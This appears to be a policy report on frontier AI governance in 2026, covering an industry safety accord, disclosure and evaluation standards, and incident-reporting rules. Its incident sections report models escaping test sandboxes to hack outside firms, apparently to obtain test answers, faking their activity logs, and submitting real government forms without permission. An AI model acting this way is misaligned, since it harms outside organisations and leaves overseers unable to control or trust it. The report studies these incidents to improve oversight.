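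*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises what people familiar with the project told reporters in late September. The body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The three labs hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The body's enforcement powers were still undefined.

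This remit is closer to what treaty negotiators could use than any of the earlier promises. Three of the leading labs would produce comparable records if they reported incidents under one definition, and a common certificate could give auditors similar standing at each lab. The labs originally wanted federal oversight, and turned to self-regulation after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The government's absence therefore reflects a political defeat at least as much as a preference for independence. The authority would have no official standing with foreign governments unless Washington later adopted its rules.

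Competitors outside the group were suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. His objection is serious because tests that need a lot of computing power and specialist staff would burden Cohere more than Google. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the body (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

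### The Accord

Zuckerberg then proposed an alternative, an industry accord. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, whom he sat next to at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support for it. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord that day, as did Trump.

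The text fits on one page, with a second for signatures. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Mascellino sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
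2. An internal checking team. Other staff confirm that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

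The design is familiar from corporate finance, where internal auditors, outside accountants and an audit committee check the same books. Problems can therefore reach a company's leaders by more than one route. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the fourth layer, staff or auditors with such a warning could take it to directors who do not run the business, though those directors might not be willing to delay a valuable product.

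The hacking clause also shows that the signatories were responding to the year's intrusions by models under test, which gave them a shared example of what they wanted to prevent. Anthropic alone had reported four such intrusions.

But the information from these layers stays mostly inside the company. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell a government, another lab or the public about an incident. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their evaluators and need not publish the findings. Outsiders might therefore learn only that an audit took place, even if the board learned a lot from it.

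The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This promise could matter more than the four layers, because it gives six competitors a continuing reason to work out common definitions. The Accord currently creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but also said such complex models are hard for anyone to get inside.

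Commentators disagree about whether the Accord is a real first step. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a largely positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's point is the stronger one here, because six companies could all keep the Accord while their auditors examined different things in different ways, leaving no way to compare the results.

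Zuckerberg and Amodei called the Accord a start, whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took that to mean Sacks thought the work was finished.

### Deadlines in December and January

As first signed, the Accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force, which is responsible for following it up, adopted its charter in October, according to Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives these deadlines:

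| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

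The December statement lists SpaceX, while most reports of the signing named xAI. Both names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX took over xAI earlier in 2026 and Musk signed for the business that makes Grok.

Dates make the Accord easier to check, as the Paris deadline did for the Seoul commitments. By the beginning of January, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has named an auditor. The last item is a weaker commitment, since each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

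The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. The Standards Authority, which was supposed to certify auditors, may not open until after the signatories have hired theirs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still ask their auditors to seek certification later. If the labs don't, they will have weakened their own project by meeting the Accord's deadline.

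The deadline may require little new from companies that already work with outside evaluators, or that host embedded assessors with nearly the same access as staff, but it could require more of the others. In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, the Accord may be deep for some signatories and shallow for others. A perfect score in January would not show which signatories had to change their practices to comply.

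### What competitors can agree on, and who is missing

The successive arrangements differ in what they would let outsiders learn.

| Arrangement | Companies | Public reporting | Incidents | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Capabilities and limits of models | General promise to share information on risks | External red-teaming |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Safety frameworks | General promise to work towards sharing information | External testing |
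| Framework under the June 2026 order | Not public | None known | None known | Government review before release |
| The Accord, 2026 | 6 | None required | No outside reporting required | Auditor hired by the company |
| Standards Authority, planned | 3 | Not yet known | Common reporting standard | Certified auditors |

The labs have managed to agree despite competing. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, even though its signatories held sharply different views of the danger. Two weeks before signing, Huang had called public warnings about AI "irresponsible", while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Their agreement could mean that the text demands very little, but it also shows that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same process for checking it. That is encouraging for diplomacy, because the US and China would need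 to do the same.

The labs have struggled to agree on details. Only three are known to be planning common incident reports and certified auditors, and the head of a fourth lobbied against their plan before drafting a lighter one. The wider agreement leaves each company to decide the details. The Accord also requires less public disclosure than most of the same companies promised in 2023 and 2024. Its audits might reveal more about a lab than a published report does, but they will not help a foreign government decide whether to trust the lab if the results stay with the board.

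The White House's role makes it hard to know how much of this the companies would have done on their own. The president hosted the lunch, signed the text and later supplied officials to negotiate the dates. Labs may have signed partly to avoid stricter rules, which would fit their record since 2023. The planned Standards Authority is better evidence of what competitors will do unprompted, because the three labs continued with it after the administration's draft order failed. That evidence will be much stronger once the authority exists and a member has reported something to it that reflects badly on that member.

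Several important companies have not signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments, but neither signed this time, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Both companies develop their own models and run many of the data centres that other developers depend on, so their absence would matter for any standard on computing records. Cohere and the smaller developers of open-weight models are outside both the Accord and the planned authority.

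Every signatory of the Accord is American. The Seoul signatories included companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Zhipu from China. The Seoul commitments were weaker in some respects and many signatories missed the deadline, but Chinese and American developers had at least signed the same text.

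## What must labs publish for outsiders to compare them?

Labs have mostly published the safety documents they promised, but readers can rarely use them to tell which lab is more careful. Each lab chooses its own tests, runs them in its own way and decides what to leave out. A shared list of facts that every lab must publish would help, though some facts should probably stay private because publishing them would help competitors and thieves more than the public.

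### What a lab could disclose

| Item | What an outsider learns | What a rival or attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and conditions | What the model can do, and how hard the testers pushed it | Some insight into getting the most out of a model |
| Safeguards and how well they work | Whether users can reach dangerous abilities | Hints about which defences to attack |
| Computing power used in training | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold | A measure of how efficient the lab's methods are |
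| Internal use of unreleased models | What the lab's best systems do before the public sees them | The size of the lab's lead, and some of its plans |
| Security measures | Whether a thief could plausibly steal the weights | A map of the defences, if the description is detailed |
| Changes to the safety framework | Whether the lab has loosened a promise | Almost nothing |

Publishing framework changes should be the easiest item to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the revised frameworks in which they loosened their promises. That is how outsiders know about the changes, and competitors probably gained little from reading them.

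Internal use of models is much harder to report on. A report published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about risks during the months when only the lab's staff had the model. But a lab that describes its unreleased models also shows competitors how far ahead it is.

If labs published how much computation they used to train a model, outsiders could see whether it exceeds the limits in laws and treaty proposals. But competitors could compare that figure with the model's test scores to estimate how efficiently the lab uses computation. A competitor who learns that another lab reached the same result with a third of the computation knows that a better method exists. Labs could reveal less by publishing a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

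### Four existing forms

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, sometimes called a model card, which a lab publishes with a new model to describe how the model was tested and what safeguards it has. Labs don't use a common template for these cards.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes part of this practice mandatory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its fuller requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models,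 every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law does not require particular tests or a format, and a lab can comply by putting the required information in its system card. Two labs could therefore both comply and publish results that nobody can compare.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires labs to disclose much more, but mostly to regulators. A lab that signs its safety chapter sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report contains every test result relevant to understanding severe risks, an account of how the lab ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also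 outlines the techniques the lab intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. The lab must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

The fourth form is a voluntary questionnaire from the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs it. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* covers an organisation's practices and policies, such as how it assesses risks and shares information. The OECD hopes the answers will make risk measures comparable, but they mostly help readers compare companies' stated practices and are much less useful for comparing their models' capabilities.

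The first round produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD announcement republished by EACCNY, a New York business chamber. The total was still 25 in May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a tracker from the AI policy nonprofit CAIDP. A simpler second version of the reporting framework appeared later that month, and OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. That first list included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator, but not Anthropic.

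| | System card | SB 53 | EU Code | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Lab's choice | Law with civil penalties | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Voluntary |
| Main reader | Public | Public, with some reports to the state | AI Office | Public |
| Test results | Lab's choice | Summaries | Full results, methods and samples | Mainly describes practices |
| Updates | Lab's choice | Report with each new or substantially modified model | At least every six months for top models, with exceptions | Yearly, by invitation |
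| Omissions | Lab's choice | Lab must explain redactions where it safely can | None for the AI Office, unless national security law requires them | Lab decides what to answer |

The Californian and European rules overlap enough for one framework to serve both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. But the two regimes set different thresholds. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of California's. California defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Code lets each lab define its own risk tiers, provided they are measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A lab can satisfy both regimes by writing more, but the fullest account goes to the AI Office, and Californian officials and the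 public may never see it.

### Why two scores often cannot be compared

A published score depends on the model and whatever the testers add to it. The most important addition is usually the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and guides it through a task.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 customer-service tasks with the same simulated customer, changing only the scaffold.

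| Model | Tasks solved, best scaffold | Tasks solved, worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 11 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
| Claude Haiku | 10 (67%) | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 10 (67%) | 6 (40%) |

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's best result and Anthropic had published Sonnet's worst, GPT-4o would have appeared to lead by 10 tasks to 8. The same scaffold was worst for all three models, and with it Sonnet led GPT-4o by 8 tasks to 6. Scores also varied by chance, with Sonnet solving 13 tasks instead of 11 when the researchers repeated one of its tests unchanged. With so few tasks, the example is better evidence against trusting single runs than it is of how much scaffolds matter.

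Larger comparisons show the same pattern. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software faults. Among models with entries on at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 15.6 percentage points, compared with a median gap of 12.0 between models on the same scaffold. One pairing of model and scaffold appeared on three different dates and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, presumably because its developers kept changing the scaffold.

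The problem may persist as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a test of general assistant tasks, found that more capable models were no less sensitive to the scaffold, and called a comparison of two models on two different scaffolds "close to uninterpretable". How much scaffolds change the ranking of models depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated agreement between scaffolds at 0.852 on one test and 0.151 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement, though the lower estimate is very uncertain.

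The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. If testers count the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the chance of a pass is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

If a model succeeds on 30 per cent of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Five attempts also use roughly five times as much computation as one, so a tight computing budget can lower a score by ruling out retries. Whether a test should require one success or five depends on the danger, since an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, while a hospital relying on a model needs it to work every time.

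Labs also have different incentives on different tests. A lab wants a high score on a commercial test, so it has good reason to use its best scaffold. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a low score is more convenient, and a weak scaffold or a small budget will help keep the score low.

Even on a multiple-choice test, testers can let the model write its answer or measure the probability it assigns to each option. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this choice changed one model's score by 56 points, another's by 12.6 and a third's by 1.6. The 56-point gap came from a mismatch between the prompt format and the scoring method, which a reader could not have spotted from the test's name alone.

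A common protocol would have to fix, or at least record:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safety filters were on
- the tasks, the prompts and examples that come with them, and any overlap with the training data
- the scaffold, including tools and internet access
- the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and the limits on time and computation
- the scoring method, and how much results vary when testers repeat the test

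Scores would be easier to compare if every lab had to use the same scaffold, but that scaffold might suit some models better than others and hide what the rest can do. Labs should therefore publish two results for each dangerous capability, one from a common scaffold and one from their best attempt to draw the capability out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a possible format for recording details of the test, the run and the model together, and applies it to 101,843 results from 5,816 models. Software can organise these details and flag missing ones, but only the lab can supply settings it never published.

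### What labs disclose least

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps in the most detail. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

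The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence that a frontier lab could do so cheaply, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and said its model cost only $10 million to build.

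The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this drop, but the indicators had changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the others stricter, so the drop exaggerates any decline in openness. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training and the number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 to seven. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The Index examined models current in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

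Companies disclosed least about the size and composition of their training data, averaging 15 per cent. They averaged 25 per cent on how much people use their models and for what, and 26 per cent on computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run took. Developers revealed the least about computation for the models that outside researchers believe used the most.

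Twelve companies published results on what their models could do, but only two released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM made those tests repeatable. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

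### Objections, and disclosure in tiers

The most serious objection is that a lab can publish everything on the list and still mislead its readers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The Code's random samples offer some protection, because the AI Office can read them and request additional samples. Repeatable tests would offer more protection. Even without them, publication commits the lab to specific claims that an auditor could later test.

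Disclosure can also put candid labs at a disadvantage. Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks may expose a company to lawsuits, whereas reporting capabilities helps it sell its product. A lab that searches thoroughly for dangerous behaviour in its models will probably find more to report than one that barely looks. Requiring all labs to run the same tests would reduce this disadvantage.

Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and many regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. These are good reasons to leave detailed data sources out of a safety standard, which doesn't need most of them. Computing power is harder to leave out because many laws and treaty proposals depend on it.

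The Index suggests that labs can reveal something useful even about security, where secrecy sounds most reasonable. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed measures against the theft of their models. Those two had cited security as a reason to withhold other items. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail weakens security little or not at all. A lab can describe the kinds of attacker it defends against without publishing the layout of its network. Labs need similar care when reporting on safeguards, because attackers could reuse a published list of prompts that defeated a filter.

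The usual answer to these worries is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and governments or auditors get the rest. The European Commission's Code already works this way, as does SB 53 for labs' internal use of their models. The American labs Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and so have agreed to send a foreign regulator largely unredacted reports on their most capable models. That is an encouraging precedent, but the EU is an ally and can restrict access to a large market. The same labs do not offer their main models in China, so Beijing has no similar leverage over them. Tiered disclosure also leaves the public dependent on officials who may lack the time or skill to read what they receive.

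### What an international agreement could reuse

Dated records of framework changes could be included in an international agreement almost unchanged. The Code already requires a version number and an explanation of each change, and neither reveals anything a rival could exploit. The record of test conditions would be more valuable, because governments that wanted common test methods could adopt it without exchanging the most sensitive results. They could start with ordinary tasks and leave out anything that would help someone build a weapon.

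Publishing computing power as a range would suit an agreement that required notice of large training runs. Governments would have to agree on which training counts toward the total. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning. A treaty that counted only the original run would let a lab pass the threshold without notice by continuing to train a finished model.

Governments could use reports on internal use in the confidential yearly exchange that Scher and colleagues propose, though they would have to add details of purpose and hardware to what California collects. The US government would probably want to remove anything that revealed a lab's next methods before it shared such a report with China. Rivals should not exchange detailed security measures, but an auditor whom both governments accepted could confirm that a lab met an agreed level of protection.

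## What would a shared incident-reporting standard contain?

Incident reports cover events that a model's developer didn't plan, unlike transparency reports, which describe the model as the developer tested it. Several labs had to explain such events in 2026, mostly without a law that clearly required it. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in American state laws. A shared standard would therefore need a better definition of an incident and rules on who reports it, to whom, how fast and in what detail. It would also have to specify who investigates and who learns the result.

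### What happened in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the attack involved about 700 agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools with little supervision. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took days longer to trace the attack to its own tests, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

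OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and its technical report acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the disclosure, developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms.

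| Lab | What its models did | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI disclosed its role five days later |
| OpenAI | Breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare health scheme | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox a month after discovering the breach |
| Anthropic | Gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases | Anthropic disclosed them, starting in late July |
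| Anthropic | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | Anthropic told the government, and disclosed the episode in October |
| Meta | Reached beyond a test environment | Meta disclosed it in August |
| Google | Hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public almost two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked |

The visa applications did little damage but are hard to classify, because a model under test acted on a real government service without permission, though nobody hacked anything. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. This happened across May and August. The department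 processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

### What counts as an incident

Most definitions of an incident are based on harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The OECD's definition covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property or the environment. The OECD calls events that could plausibly lead to one of these harms "hazards" and puts them in a separate category.

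American state laws set a much higher bar. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in essentially the same way. It must fall into one of four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
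- a catastrophic risk comes about, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) were unsure whether the breach met any of that category's conditions. They could not tell from public accounts whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the hardest condition to prove was that an attack with limited financial damage had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

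The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The wording of the law favours their reading.

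Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency-services office, told state legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". More than two weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, published their investigation. They found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be difficult to meet. The law is flawed because a lab has to know whether its model was deceptive before it has a duty to report, although one purpose of a report is to help people find that out.

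One argument for a high reporting threshold is that trivial reports could overwhelm a small state office, and Snow's office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But California asks for so little information in each report that it could accept many more. Legislators had also narrowed some of the categories before the law passed, to cover only events causing actual harm. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

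In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a different kind of definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Under this definition, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that breaks the limits its operator has set. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the lab. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions would not be the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

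This would be a better basis for a shared standard than the state definition, since a lab can usually tell that an agent crossed a boundary before it knows how dangerous that was. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too, though people could argue about whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work. Without a common scale, one lab might report such forms within a day while another only logged them internally.

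The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposes changing the laws in a similar direction. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that labs report incidents, that independent people investigate them or that other developers learn from them. It recommends requiring labs to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Almost all of the 2026 cases arose in tests, so a standard limited to released models would have missed them.

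### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The rules differ on almost every point. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, gives governments and companies 29 criteria for describing an incident but does not require anyone to report.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No legal force |
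| Threshold | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception showing materially higher catastrophic risk | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Harms similar to the EU's, with hazards defined separately |
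| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | None |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable public authority | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Whoever adopts the framework |

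Illinois's law also sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027. The EU Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. They can start with a short notice, send updates while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final report afterwards. Reporting in stages is more practical than a single deadline, because engineers who are still containing a model cannot also write a full account of why it escaped. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest a simple notice when a detailed report would get in the way of the response.

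All of these deadlines depend on when the clock starts. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule that started on discovery would not have shortened the first two months of that delay. A lab could also delay a report by putting off the decision that an event qualifies. A common standard should start the clock when staff first have reason to suspect an incident, and require labs to record when it happened, when they detected it and when they notified someone.

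SB 53 places the main reporting duty on every frontier developer, including those too small for the law's fuller transparency requirements, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. But developers are not always the first to learn of an incident. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, and the Google incident took place in another organisation's test. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also includes users and victims among those who might report. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argue more broadly for combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. GovAI wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, which would help victims work out which lab to contact.

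Open-weight models pose a bigger problem because their developers may never learn how other people use them. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a self-spreading computer worm. Frontier labs that fully followed a common standard could still have nothing to report about such an attack, so outside researchers and the affected organisations would need a way to report it.

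### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House task force that follows up on the Accord told developers to disclose any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

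At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including how to control models and who is accountable for them, according to Gold. The task force's 120 days run until about mid-February 2027.

The October guidance, published the next day, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. When reporting an incident, a lab should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want labs to rehearse their incident response and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems.

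The task force also covers jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards, while the agencies concentrate on models that cross a boundary without being told to. Labs could use one form for both if it recorded who or what initiated the action. The standard would also need to define "immediately" as a number of hours so that others can tell whether a lab complied.

### Following the Hugging Face breach to a government

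Officials concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the breach, and California relied on what the company chose to disclose. The state's attorney general later announced an investigation. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 5 August to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, counting from its announcement on 21 July, and less time if it had recognised its role sooner. The New York and Illinois laws would have set shorter deadlines if they had been in force, but their shared definition would probably have excluded the breach too.

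European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to a report carried by Euronext. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to do so. Fischer and Presta note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers testing at all, because it has an exemption for research.

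But OpenAI had signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The AI Office was also due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August, so OpenAI had a practical reason to be open with the Office. The two outcomes reflect OpenAI's choices as well as the difference between Californian and European law. They don't show that the EU can compel a report about a model under test.

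The October guidance would have called for a federal notification as soon as OpenAI recognised the breach as a control incident. It might also have covered the irregular activity in May, as an earlier incident or a near miss. If OpenAI had investigated that activity and reported it then, officials would have had weeks to warn other companies before the breach. This is the strongest argument for including near misses. However, it assumes that OpenAI would have understood the warning signs, and the company's report suggests it didn't.

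### What a report says and who investigates

SB 53 asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. That might be enough to alert an official but not to explain what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face breach that a fuller report could answer:

- How hard was it to escape the test environment, and had the lab secured it properly?
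- Did the instructions or incentives push the models towards this behaviour?
- How did the models differ from those available to the public?
- How long did the lab take to detect the breach, contain it and warn the victim?
- Had there been similar incidents before?
- When will the lab use the models again, and with what new safeguards?

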